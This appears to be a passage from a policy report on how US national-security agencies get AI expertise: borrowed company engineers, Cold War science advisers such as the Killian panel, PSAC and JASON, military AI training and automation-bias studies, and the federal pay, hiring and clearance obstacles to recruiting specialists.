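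The appeals court's reasoning could also apply well beyond Anthropic, because every developer can influence its own models, and its engineers are especially well placed to do so when they work inside the agency. To limit this risk, the June memorandum forbids material changes that the government has not approved. Someone other than the engineer who made a change must then be able to recognize it as material. Borrowing experts therefore works best where an agency already has a few of its own, even if the visitors know far more.

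Borrowing engineers from several companies would leave agencies less exposed if they lost one of them. After its deal with Anthropic ended, the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, Curry reports. But engineers from one company cannot fully replace those from another, since each group knows its own model best. The NSA, for example, wanted Anthropic's people because it wanted to use Mythos. The temporary waivers in the White House memorandum could keep an otherwise banned company in place for "mission-critical applications," but agency heads must report each waiver to two of the president's senior advisers.

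## The case for independent scientific advisers and the Cold War record

Engineers on loan from Anthropic or Google have an employer that wants the agency's business, and the agency's own engineers may have superiors who have already committed to a product. Advocates of independent advice therefore want agencies to consult scientists who hold clearances but earn their living elsewhere, usually at a university, and who lose little by telling an official that a favorite program will not work. In Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, Steven Aftergood, a secrecy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, called such advice a "reality check" for Pentagon officials.

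The case relies heavily on the 1950s, when President Eisenhower brought outside scientists into decisions about missiles, spy planes and nuclear tests. He expected generals and admirals to ask for more weapons and troops, and he "didn't want to be held captive by these views," the historian David Mindell says in MIT AeroAstro's *How MIT's 10th president shaped the Cold War*.

### The Killian panel, 1954–55

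Eisenhower feared a Soviet surprise attack and asked a little-known committee of science advisers to explore what technology could do about it. James Killian, the president of MIT and an administrator with no scientific training, directed the study and recruited 42 scientists and engineers from across the country. They split into three groups, on offensive forces, continental defense and intelligence. Between September 1954 and February 1955 they held 307 meetings with defense and intelligence organizations, and they could look into any defense program. They delivered a 190-page report to Eisenhower and briefed his National Security Council a month later.

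Edwin Land, cofounder of Polaroid, led the intelligence group, which he kept small enough to fit into a taxi. Land later told Killian that the group would interview the generals and admirals in charge of intelligence and "come away worried" because the officers could not answer its questions.

The panel's best-known success was the U-2, a spy plane that flew above 70,000 feet. In April 1954 Gen. Curtis LeMay, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers, walked out of a briefing on such a plane. He said he could put cameras in his bombers if he wanted photographs, according to the Association of Former Intelligence Officers. That November Killian and Land wrote to the CIA director, urging him to pursue Lockheed's design. Less than two years later the U-2 was flying over the Soviet Union (National Security Archive, 2002).

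The CIA's official history, *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), describes the U-2's early supporters and an Air Force panel that had looked at the plane before Killian and Land took it up. Their contribution was to take it privately to Eisenhower, who could overrule the Air Force. He approved the plane, kept it out of the written report for security reasons, and asked that the project be kept clear of the Defense Department's bureaucracy.

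On most subjects, including missiles, the agencies that the panel had examined had a chance to comment on its advice before anyone acted on it. The panel wanted the government to recognize the Air Force's existing intercontinental missile program as an effort "of highest priority," as quoted by the Air Force Historical Foundation. According to its 1955 minutes, the National Security Council sent the panel's recommendations to the agencies concerned, which had two months to study them and estimate the cost. The council took up the replies in August, and Eisenhower gave the missile top priority in September.

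The members were less independent than their reputation suggests. Land's company made photographic equipment, and he was recommending a plane designed solely to carry cameras. MIT had run a laboratory with the Air Force since 1951. Killian's deputy, James Fisk, was an executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which developed missiles for the Army. Still, most members did not depend on the particular office whose plans they were judging, which is a weaker but useful kind of independence.

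The advisers' recommendations also went beyond science. At the March briefing, Eisenhower asked whether the United States should support a moratorium on testing nuclear weapons above a certain size, since the country was so far ahead. Fisk advised against it, arguing that the country needed more tests to tailor its weapons to different military uses. Physicists could estimate what another test might achieve, but whether the result was worth giving up a moratorium was not a scientific question.

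### The President's Science Advisory Committee, 1957–73

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and alarmed the American public. In response, Eisenhower made Killian his special assistant for science and technology that November, moved the advisory committee into the White House and enlarged it as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). According to the Eisenhower Library's *White House Office, Office of the Special Assistant for Science and Technology* (1977), the president appointed the committee's members, but the committee nominated its own chairman, who was also the special assistant. The committee therefore had a spokesman who saw the president almost daily.

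The work of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) on missile defense is probably the best evidence for independent advice. The Army wanted to build Nike-Zeus, a system for shooting down incoming missiles. PSAC's *Report of the AICBM Panel* (1959) lists the people the panel heard. Bell Telephone Laboratories, which was developing Nike-Zeus, presented the system, but the panel also heard from a company that designed decoys and from the Air Force and its contractors, who were working out how to get American warheads past a Soviet defense. The Army had little reason to arrange such a hearing. Killian's *Notes by Killian for Presentation to the President* passed on the conclusion that Nike-Zeus could not help protect American nuclear forces before 1964 or 1965. The Kennedy administration later decided not to deploy it.

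The committee could also call on the nuclear laboratories. In January 1958 the physicist Nicholas Christofilos suggested a military use for electrons trapped in the earth's magnetic field. At the suggestion of the President's Science Advisory Committee (1959), 25 scientists had met at a University of California laboratory by late February to work through the theory. Later that year the United States tested the idea by exploding nuclear weapons at the edge of space.

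Scientists with this kind of access could still be wrong. In 1957, a panel of Eisenhower's outside advisers warned of a "missile gap" that proved not to exist.

The Geneva conference of experts in the summer of 1958 shows another limit. Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to know whether monitors could detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. Fisk led the American scientists. After seven weeks, experts from both sides agreed that a network of roughly 180 monitoring posts, backed by inspections, could detect and identify explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Eisenhower used the result to open negotiations.

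The experts had relied heavily on a single American test in Nevada for their findings on underground explosions. More underground tests that autumn showed that telling explosions from earthquakes would be much harder than expected. When American officials brought the new data to the negotiations, the Soviets refused to reopen the agreed findings. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests. The scientists at Geneva were well qualified, but they had too little data, and governments treated a provisional estimate as settled fact. The Soviet delegation had also included a senior diplomat, while the Americans had sent scientists because they regarded the meeting as technical.

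In the 1960s a President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) panel on missile defense against China tried to separate technical advice from policy. The panel wrote in its *Report Prepared by the Strategic Military Panel* that it had "attempted to focus on the technical aspects," but it acknowledged that broader issues must weigh heavily in the decision. That separation broke down under President Nixon, when former presidential science advisers publicly opposed his missile defense plan. In 1970 Richard Garwin, a PSAC member who had led a confidential review of the supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted to build, testified to Congress against the plane. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973 and gave the science adviser's duties to the head of the National Science Foundation.

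Killian told the National Security Council in 1955 that panel members had a duty to protect the confidential nature of their relationship with the government. Officials can therefore ignore an adviser's confidential advice without anyone knowing, and if the adviser breaks that confidentiality, all the others may lose their access.

### JASON and its study of AI

JASON is a group of scientists, mostly professors, who have studied technical problems for the Pentagon and other agencies since 1960. They do most of the work in the summer, and many hold clearances. JASON chooses its own members. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, stopped funding the group after it refused to admit people DARPA had proposed, and another Pentagon office took over the contract. The agency that commissions a study chooses the question, pays for the work, decides what information the scientists may see,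 and receives the report.

In 2016 a Pentagon research office asked JASON to explain the recent advances in AI and assess whether they were leading to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. JASON responded with *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The group received no classified briefings and none on the Pentagon's own AI programs. Of its 17 briefers, only Peter Norvig of Google came from a company.

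JASON was mostly right about deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. It called the effect on AI "nothing short of revolutionary" but explained why the military should still be careful. In one experiment it described, a network identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After researchers added a pattern too faint for people to see, the network classified the panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. JASON argued that nobody could know how a network with millions of adjustable values would respond to every input, so the usual ways of verifying software might not work.

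It also noted that cutting-edge research was moving to large organizations with enough data and chips. The independent advisers said the Pentagon would also need in-house expertise to remain a "smart buyer," with its own research program and a group of knowledgeable program officers.

JASON's advice on AGI now looks mistaken. It saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI," thought that deep learning might affect it "only modestly," and recommended a modest research budget. One short paragraph in its report describes training a network to predict the next word of a sentence, and adds that such a network could translate or answer questions. Within a few years, companies had used next-word prediction, with a new network design and on a far larger scale, to build general-purpose models such as Claude Mythos Preview. JASON had written that AI was advancing "in a domain specific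 manner," but the same kind of model now writes software, translates and breaks into computers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports on a September 2025 forum in the US Capitol about what AGI would mean for national security. A 2025 defense bill proposed a Pentagon committee to prepare for AGI, according to Improve the News' *NDAA Bill Proposes Pentagon AI Futures Committee for AGI Preparedness*.

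In JASON's defense, it was describing the field as it stood in 2016, and it quoted a panel of prominent AI researchers who agreed. It also saw how its conclusion might prove wrong. Computers at the time could recognize a street musician in a photograph but could not discuss whether a passerby would leave a tip, and JASON thought a large enough dataset might change that. But apart from telling the Pentagon to keep track of the field, it did not work out what officials should do if more data and larger networks kept erasing the boundary between ordinary AI and AGI.

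Different briefers might have helped. OpenAI and Google's DeepMind were openly trying to build AGI in 2016, and nobody from either is on JASON's list. Because their researchers would have had a commercial reason to exaggerate, an agency would want professors to question them, but JASON never met them.

### What became of JASON and the Pentagon's boards

In 2019 the Pentagon decided not to renew JASON's contract. It said it no longer needed the advice, according to the International Business Times, and Gizmodo's *Secretive Group of Elite Scientists Saved From Pentagon Budget Cuts* reported that military leaders presented the decision as a way to save money. Other agencies ordered their own studies through the same contract, so they risked losing access to JASON too. In a letter quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, members of Congress from both parties protested that the decision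 could deprive the agencies "of sober and sound advice."

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, stepped in to keep JASON going until January 2020. The Exchange Monitor noted that this contract covered only the agency's own studies. JASON survived, and the National Science Foundation published one of its studies in 2024, but the group had lost the broad Pentagon contract that let any agency send it a question. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) saw a wider trend against independent advice, since the Navy had recently closed its own research advisory committee.

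The Pentagon also had two standing boards whose members it appointed. The Defense Science Board, founded in 1956, studied scientific and technical problems. The Defense Innovation Board, founded in 2016, advised on adopting the technology industry's methods and products. On January 29, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered their merger into what became the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. In its announcement, the War Department (2026) criticized "indecisive overlapping groups that delay results." Merging two boards with overlapping work is reasonable in itself. The new board met for three days in May. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) listed the session as closed to the public, so outsiders cannot easily tell how freely the board's members speak.

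The Defense Innovation Board's main advice on AI was a set of ethical principles for military use, which the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Defense One (2026) reported that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention these principles and instead requires officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts. A few weeks later, Anthropic was punished for refusing to loosen its limits on military use. The Pentagon was free to change its policy, but nobody on an advisory board could make it explain why the old principles no longer applied.

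PSAC and JASON both came into conflict with the officials they advised. Even independent advisers depend on someone in government for contracts, clearances and questions to study. JASON lasted longer than PSAC partly because it had more than one customer. Congress could give advisers some protection by setting aside money for studies that several agencies could request.

### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

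The Killian panel could see everything it wanted to because the government owned or paid for nearly all of it. Federal laboratories designed the nuclear weapons, universities ran some of those laboratories, and many of the country's leading physicists had worked on weapons or radar during the Second World War. A professor could therefore be both independent and fully informed. Companies, by contrast, build nearly all frontier AI, and universities build almost none. Eisenhower could order the military to open its files, but a president has no general power to make OpenAI disclose its research.

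Independent advisers are also harder to find. Many leading AI academics consult for companies, own shares in them or depend on them for computing. Eric Schmidt was executive chairman of Google's parent company when he became the first head of the Defense Innovation Board. A panel that excluded everyone with such ties might know the academic research well but learn too late what companies could do with it, as JASON did.

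Supporters can reply that the government never held all the knowledge itself. Lockheed designed the U-2, and Bell Telephone Laboratories designed Nike-Zeus. Outside scientists could question these companies because the government was a customer, and it is also a customer of the AI companies. The Pentagon could use its contracts to require access for a cleared panel. A panel could also examine the test results that the Commerce Department's testing center and the NSA already have, without negotiating with every company.

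PSAC also partly addressed conflicts of interest by hearing from people whose interests clashed. A panel studying a new Anthropic model could do the same by questioning its developers, engineers from rival companies, and the people who defend the networks it might attack. Some panel members could be former company researchers who have sold their shares. They would still recognize an evasive answer even as their knowledge of how to build models gradually went out of date.

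This reply works best for finished models. A contract gives an agency rights over what it buys, but seldom over a developer's unreleased experiments, which are the best evidence of what models will be able to do in two years. The Pentagon asked JASON that kind of question about future capabilities in 2016. To get a better answer today, Congress would probably have to require companies to open their research to a cleared panel. The companies would object that a professor who sees their secrets may work for a competitor within a year.

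A part-time panel is also too slow for routine decisions. It could judge whether the NSA's classified test measures what officials think it measures, but it could not review every new version of every model. It could not carry out its own advice either. In 1955 the agencies had staff who could work out what Killian's recommendations would cost and then build the missiles. An agency with no AI engineers would have to hire a contractor to explain the panel's advice.

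## The case for training the people already in uniform

Advocates of training argue that people whose main job isn't AI make most of the decisions about it, from the sergeant who checks a target to the contracting officer who reads a sales pitch. Evaluators, borrowed engineers and science advisers can tell a commander what a model tends to get wrong, but they will seldom be there when the commander has to act on its output. Advocates therefore consider a force that understands its tools more important than a few experts at headquarters. Col. Mark Zais, chief data scientist at US Special Operations Command, warned in a 2020 prize essay that without education, senior leaders would use AI for national security decisions "without a full grasp of the tools," as quoted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence*.

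Military crews have made fatal mistakes by trusting machines too much or too little, in situations where an adviser in Washington could not have stepped in. Two accidents with Patriot missiles killed three people in 2003. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to an established practice of defaulting to the system's automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

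### Basic training for everyone

Congress required the Pentagon to write an AI education strategy. In that strategy, the Department of Defense (2020) called for "targeted upskilling" of the whole workforce and sorted people into six groups by what they would do with AI. Senior leaders "lead" AI, and the managers who acquire and deliver it "drive" it. Engineers "create" it, other technical staff "embed" it in working systems, and a fifth group "facilitates" it by representing users during development. Everyone else "employs" it.

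The groups make sense, since a general deciding on doctrine needs different lessons from a technician who maintains a model. But the Pentagon also needed to know who belonged to which group. Every Pentagon job already had a two-digit function code, though the codes had become outdated. In 2021, *The DOD’s Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommended reusing them for the AI groups. Without something similar, officials can count how many people finished a course, but not how many of the people who needed the course finished it.

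A follow-up study, *DOD's Emerging Digital Workforce* (2023), found little agreement on what to teach. Gehlhaus, Hodge and Rotner interviewed more than 25 people from 16 military organizations in late 2022. All the services wanted everyone to have some basic knowledge, but the Army called it "data fluency," the Space Force called it "digital fluency," and nobody had clearly defined either term. The services had begun to offer courses, such as the Army's Data 101, to people willing to study in their own time, who were probably not the people who most needed the lessons.

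One interviewee used the F-35 fighter to explain how much the necessary knowledge varies. Pilots already learn what each warning light means and how to respond. A basic AI course could teach them to check that an AI system is working within the conditions its designers expected. A more demanding course would teach pilots, testers and buyers to find faults before takeoff, for example by noticing that the real world no longer resembles the data the system learned from. The more demanding course takes far more time and needs a separate version for each mission.

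More people now learn by using a chatbot. The Pentagon offered free training when it launched its chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, and the portal had about half a million "power users" by the following September, as Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. People quickly learn through practice which chores a chatbot does well. Practice is a worse way to learn about its errors, because a user who accepts a plausible wrong answer may never find out it was wrong.

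The AI for National Security Curriculum that the White House ordered in June 2026 is supposed to go further. It must cover what the latest models mean for national security, as well as their limits and the rules for using AI. The order set no length for the training, required no test, and let agencies decide which of their staff were "relevant." It also set no schedule for updates, although a lesson on the latest models can go out of date within months.

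Graham reported that six years after the education strategy, the required training was still under development, and that Rebecca Morgan, who directs the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's academy, called it "very basic." A short course of this kind can teach staff not to paste secrets into the wrong system and to check a chatbot's sources, but it is unlikely to teach them much more.

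The Pentagon's plans for its cyber workforce are more demanding. Mark Gorak, who helps run that workforce, announced in November that AI would become a "fundamental requirement" in training for all its cybersecurity roles. The workforce has 79 such roles and is 24,000 people short out of about 240,000, according to Vincent's *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (2026). Gorak also wants to test job applicants on a cyber range, a simulated network where they would do the job's tasks under a strict time limit and could use AI to help.

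That is a much better test than a quiz, because it measures whether a person can do the work with the tool. But it is for applicants, and Gorak did not extend it to staff who complete the new training. It could also reward people for accepting every suggestion from the AI, since they will finish quickly and may well pass unless the examiners plant some bad suggestions.

### A little knowledge and too much trust

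Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is reliable. Horowitz and Kahn expected a person's background in AI to determine which of the two is more likely. People who know nothing about AI may distrust it, while people who know a little may think they understand it and stop checking. Only people who know a lot would trust it about as much as it deserves.

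They tested the idea in 2022 on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and published the results in a journal in 2024. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wingtips. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten scored rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then got advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they told participants that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

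Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI. From these scores they estimated how likely people were to change their answer after advice from the AI:

| Type of background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming and using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
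| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with some background in AI followed its advice more often than people with none. The increase was largest for familiarity, which is worrying because a short awareness course mostly makes people familiar with AI. Even the most familiar participants switched slightly more often than the least familiar.

The result is weaker evidence against basic training than it looks, because nobody in the experiment received AI training. Those who had learned a little on their own may have differed in other ways from those who hadn't, and a course that shows trainees the machine's mistakes could have the opposite effect. The advice was also right half the time, so switching was not necessarily an error.

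The evidence that deep knowledge solves the problem is also weak. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. The 16% in the bottom row appears to be an estimate for a perfect combined score of 1, which nobody achieved. The highest score was 0.86, for which the same formula gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background.

Officers may behave differently from the public. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answer after 14% of the advice they received, compared with 23% for the civilians. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two.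 A trainer would want trust to depend, as the cadets' did, on evidence that the tool works.

It is less clear that AI education produced the pattern. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but they were also better at identifying aircraft, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52%. Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who did well in practice switched less often, so some of the cadets' apparent good judgment about AI may just be skill at the task. The civilians had also taken the survey three years before the cadets, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Even if West Point's training did produce the pattern, it lasts years, so a required online course of perhaps an afternoon may not have the same effect.

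The experiment is even weaker evidence of how officers would use current models. Its imaginary AI gave a simple verdict and was wrong as often as it was right. A current chatbot usually gets simple questions right, and it can explain a wrong answer persuasively. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Better models could therefore make users less watchful, although there would be fewer errors to catch.

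RealKM's *AI is changing the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2025) describes research in which people with higher AI literacy were more likely to overestimate their own competence. If that holds for officers, a lecture on the technology could make them more confident without making them more careful, so a course should show trainees how often they miss a model's mistakes.

### Technical careers in uniform

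The second part of the training view is about a much smaller group, the service members who build, adapt and maintain AI systems. In December 2025 the Army announced an AI and machine learning specialty for officers, called 49B. Officers could volunteer from January 2026, and those selected were to receive graduate-level education and practice in building, deploying and maintaining AI systems. The Army already had a center that trains people in cohorts with Carnegie Mellon University, but graduates of such programs had no AI specialty to join.

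The other services have taken separate approaches. The Navy created a job category for enlisted robotics specialists in 2024. Gehlhaus and colleagues had heard that it would probably have no more than a few hundred posts. When they did their interviews, the Marine Corps' plans for an AI career field had been on hold for more than two years. By 2026 the Air Force, Marines and Space Force each had a separate AI track, according to *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI considers 49B too small for the wider force's needs and objects that specialists can't move easily between services.

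ARI illustrates the problem with a fictional petty officer who teaches himself to program and builds a tool that saves his command thousands of hours. His superiors praise him and send him back to his standard career. He can't transfer to the robotics specialty because the Navy accepted transfers from only seven job categories and his is not one of them.

Real officers told Gehlhaus and colleagues similar stories. The military moves people to new posts every few years, and officers generally need to hold certain leadership jobs to win promotion. One officer doing important digital work was willing to risk his career to continue it, but his superiors made him a department head anyway. Another interviewee, who said that a promotion board spends 13 seconds on each candidate, did not expect the current assignment to lead to promotion, however useful it was. Rotation also removes senior officers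 who protect specialists. When one who had championed a project left, his replacement changed its scope.

A recognized specialty should help with promotion, since a board can look for people with that code and judge them by their technical work. It does less to keep people from being rotated out of technical jobs. An officer who spends two years on a graduate degree and three in a technical post before moving to an unrelated job gives the Army only three years of expert work. Warrant officers, who serve mainly as technical specialists and have fewer command duties, may be a better fit. The Army was already considering a technology specialty for them when CSET did its interviews.

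New specialties also meet resistance inside the services. Because Congress limits the number of people in uniform, each new AI post usually has to come out of another community's allotment. One interviewee called the result "billet anxiety" (a billet is a funded post). Civilian staff are easier to add in this respect, but changing a civilian post's job category can take years, and many managers don't bother.

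Training specialists can also work against training everyone else. Some interviewees feared that if the military created a separate career field for AI, other personnel would feel excused from learning about it. Gehlhaus and colleagues replied that the military has cybersecurity specialists and still requires everyone to take annual cybersecurity training. That shows the two can coexist, though people who have taken these compulsory courses may doubt how much the general training achieves.

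### What trained officers still cannot judge

Critics object that literacy will never enable anyone to judge a frontier model. An officer with good basic training, reviewing the British tests of Claude Mythos Preview, might ask whether the simulated network had any defenders, but would be much less likely to ask whether a cap on computing power had hidden some of the model's ability, and could not run a better test. Even a 49B officer with a master's degree will usually have trained far smaller models than those Anthropic or OpenAI builds.

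Advocates can reply that few officials have to make such a judgment. Many more have to write requirements, supervise projects and recognize when a company is exaggerating. Gehlhaus and colleagues found some acceptance within the Pentagon that it needs enough in-house expertise for this work. In 2022, Congress required training in buying AI. A contracting officer who has taken such a course can ask a vendor what the AI adds to a product and how the product performs without it, and can notice when the vendor has no good answer, even without knowing how to train a model.

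This reply is convincing for ordinary purchases and everyday use, where there are far too many decisions for a small team of experts to review. But training does not help the NSA's director decide whether a new model's hacking abilities warrant extra scrutiny. A mistake there could matter more than thousands of bad chatbot answers, so training cannot replace the evaluators.

Training may still determine whether anyone consults the evaluators in time. A commander who knows nothing about AI may not realize that a question needs an expert, and one who has taken a short course may feel able to answer it alone. The required training could address both problems by including some questions that trainees should refer to someone else, and giving them credit for doing so.

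## Why agencies struggle to hire and keep AI specialists

Training officers to refer hard questions to specialists only helps if the agency has specialists. Low pay, the usual explanation for the shortage, is one of several deterrents, along with slow clearances, hiring rules and the work itself. These deter different people. A frontier researcher would give up most of their income by joining an agency. A young academic might get a raise but lose patience during a year of vetting. A contractor who already has a clearance wouldn't have that wait but may still prefer to stay a contractor.

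These obstacles matter only once an agency advertises a job, and agencies advertise few for AI specialists. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 56,000 federal listings for technical jobs since 2016, of which just over 1,600 mention AI. AI listings rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, when President Biden's hiring campaign was under way. Between the start of 2025 and April 2026, agencies posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs that required AI expertise. The count probably misses some intelligence jobs, since intelligence agencies also recruit through their own website. Some of the listings Brookings examined were for jobs speeding up AI adoption but never mentioned AI, so a specialist looking for work might not find them.

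At least a quarter of the campaign's AI listings date from 2024 or later, so many of the people hired through them were still on probation, and easy to dismiss, when the Trump administration began cutting staff in early 2025. Brookings could not establish how many lost their jobs.

### What the government can pay

Most white-collar federal employees are paid on the General Schedule, a 15-grade pay scale. Its top salary in 2026 is $197,200, according to Kupor's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* (2025). Senior executives and senior scientific staff can earn up to $228,000, or $209,600 if their agency lacks a certified appraisal system. With bonuses, some of them can earn up to $292,300, the Vice President's salary. The general raise for 2026 was 1%.

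Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that most researchers at frontier companies earn around $1 million a year and that a few stars earn more than $30 million. These rough figures come from a pay-comparison website and news reports, but a typical frontier researcher seems to earn about five times the General Schedule's maximum. Much of the difference is stock, and agencies have no equivalent to offer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across its roughly 4,000 staff, though a few very large awards could have raised that average well above what most of them received.

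The pay gap between government and industry used to be much smaller. *Growing and Retaining AI Talent for the United States Government* (Raff, 2018) noted that the average data scientist earned about $121,000, roughly the salary halfway up the highest General Schedule grade before local adjustments. An agency could match that salary, but only by putting an ordinary data scientist in a senior grade with little room for further raises. Today, no grade comes close to a frontier researcher's pay.

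Agencies may not need to match the salaries AI companies pay top researchers. Epoch AI argues that researchers' salaries differ more than their skills do. A small improvement to a model reaches every one of its users, so a slightly better researcher can be worth a lot of money to the company. The company also can't replace that person with two weaker researchers, because it has only enough chips to run a limited number of experiments and needs someone who picks the right ones. An agency testing models gains much less from hiring a top researcher, because several competent evaluators can divide the work among themselves.

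Pay is also less of an obstacle when agencies recruit from outside the frontier companies. Epoch AI puts a postdoctoral researcher's pay at around $50,000, about a quarter of the General Schedule's maximum. An agency could offer a postdoc a large raise, though the postdoc has probably never trained a frontier model.

Rules about credentials can keep an offer far below the legal limit. In a hypothetical example from ARI, a mid-sized technology company offers $145,000 to a data science graduate who has spent two years building models. The Pentagon's advertised salary is $55,000, because an applicant without a master's degree typically can't start above the seventh pay grade. She applies anyway, hears nothing for more than five weeks, and takes the company job. The Tech Force pays early-career engineers at least $150,000, so the government can pay much more when it chooses to classify a job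 differently.

### Special authorities

Congress has given the Pentagon ways to bypass the ordinary hiring and pay rules. The Pentagon can appoint "highly qualified experts" from outside government for up to five years, without the usual competition, and set their pay individually. The cyber excepted service, a separate personnel system for civilian cyber jobs, lets managers hire more directly and add a pay supplement for scarce skills. Either option could persuade a candidate like ARI's graduate to join, though an agency still couldn't offer anything close to $1 million.

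It is hard to say how often these authorities bring in AI specialists, since the Pentagon has no full list of its AI staff. Brookings offers a rough indication from the government as a whole, where nearly 33% of AI job listings used some kind of expedited hiring, compared with 17% of other technical listings. About two-thirds of the AI listings still went through the ordinary process.

Raff thought exemptions from the pay scale would always be rare because getting one takes so much effort. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 told the military services to use special hiring and pay authorities. Some months later, ARI found that the services had not publicly released any new program for using them.

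### How long a clearance takes

Official figures for the wait for a security clearance differ because they cover different people. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has used the government-wide average for the fastest 90% of cases. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026) reported GAO's finding that a first Top Secret clearance took 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114. *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government, gives almost the same figure for late 2025.

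The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most background investigations, now includes the slowest cases in its average processing times. ClearanceJobs, a job site for people with clearances, published the latest figures for contractors' staff. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* gives a separate estimate for applicants to the intelligence agencies.

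| Group | Cases counted | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole government, late 2025 | Fastest 90% | 205 days | 92 days |
| Contractors' staff, 2026 | All | 243 days | 197 days |
| Applicants to intelligence agencies | Average after a conditional offer | 9–12 months | – |

The higher figure for contractors includes the slowest tenth of cases, so it does not show that clearances became slower in 2026. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out that the government-wide average also includes many military recruits. The older statistics are unreliable. When GAO checked data from seven agencies, it found that 86% of the timeliness figures were inaccurate, a third by 20% or more. Much of what the government published for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait.

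The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* says that the fastest 90% of Top Secret background investigations now take 60 days, down from 157. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that DCSA was using AI to make small decisions that it then passed to a person.

After a clearance investigation gathers the facts, an official must decide whether to grant the clearance. For contractors' staff, that decision takes an average of 126 days at the Top Secret level, compared with 97 days for the investigation. Faster investigations will help much less if decisions still take four months. The number of pending investigations has also grown, from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by that spring or early summer.

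The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people can start work after a preliminary vetting decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data. This helps agencies that have unclassified work for new recruits, but a specialist hired to design a classified test may spend the first months doing something else.

### An applicant in January 2026

Suppose a machine-learning researcher applies to an intelligence agency on January 5, 2026, and receives a conditional offer on March 31. That is 85 days later, close to OPM's longstanding 80-day target for filling a federal job. If vetting then took the average time, it would end between late December 2026 and the end of March 2027. She would start classified work 12 to 15 months after she applied.

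Anthropic announced the frontier model Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, one week after her offer, and another, Mythos 5, followed in June. She would still have had at least six months to wait at that point, and Anthropic's competitors were releasing models too.

If she had instead accepted a job with a defense contractor on March 31, and her case had taken the average 243 days, she would have received her clearance on November 29. Investigators would have finished around July 26, and she would have spent the rest of the time waiting for a decision.

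An applicant who already has a job can keep it until the final offer arrives, so a year's delay need not make her knowledge out of date. If she works at a frontier AI company, she will know more at the end of the year than at the start. The greater danger is that she changes her mind, because her employer can promote her or give her more stock while she waits. An applicant who is unemployed or finishing a doctorate can't easily wait that long.

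### The citizenship rule

Federal agencies can generally hire only American citizens into the civil service, regardless of the pay or how long a candidate is willing to wait. A security clearance normally requires citizenship too. The government makes exceptions, but they are too narrow for an agency to rely on when building a team.

The citizenship rule excludes a substantial part of the field, since American universities and AI companies recruit from all over the world. The share is uncertain, partly because studies of AI researchers often classify them by where they earned their first degree. Counting those with foreign first degrees would include people who have since become Americans and leave out foreign citizens who earned theirs in the United States. Naturalized citizens are eligible, but the intelligence agencies also check for "conflicting allegiances to other countries," so an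 applicant with close family abroad may face more questions.

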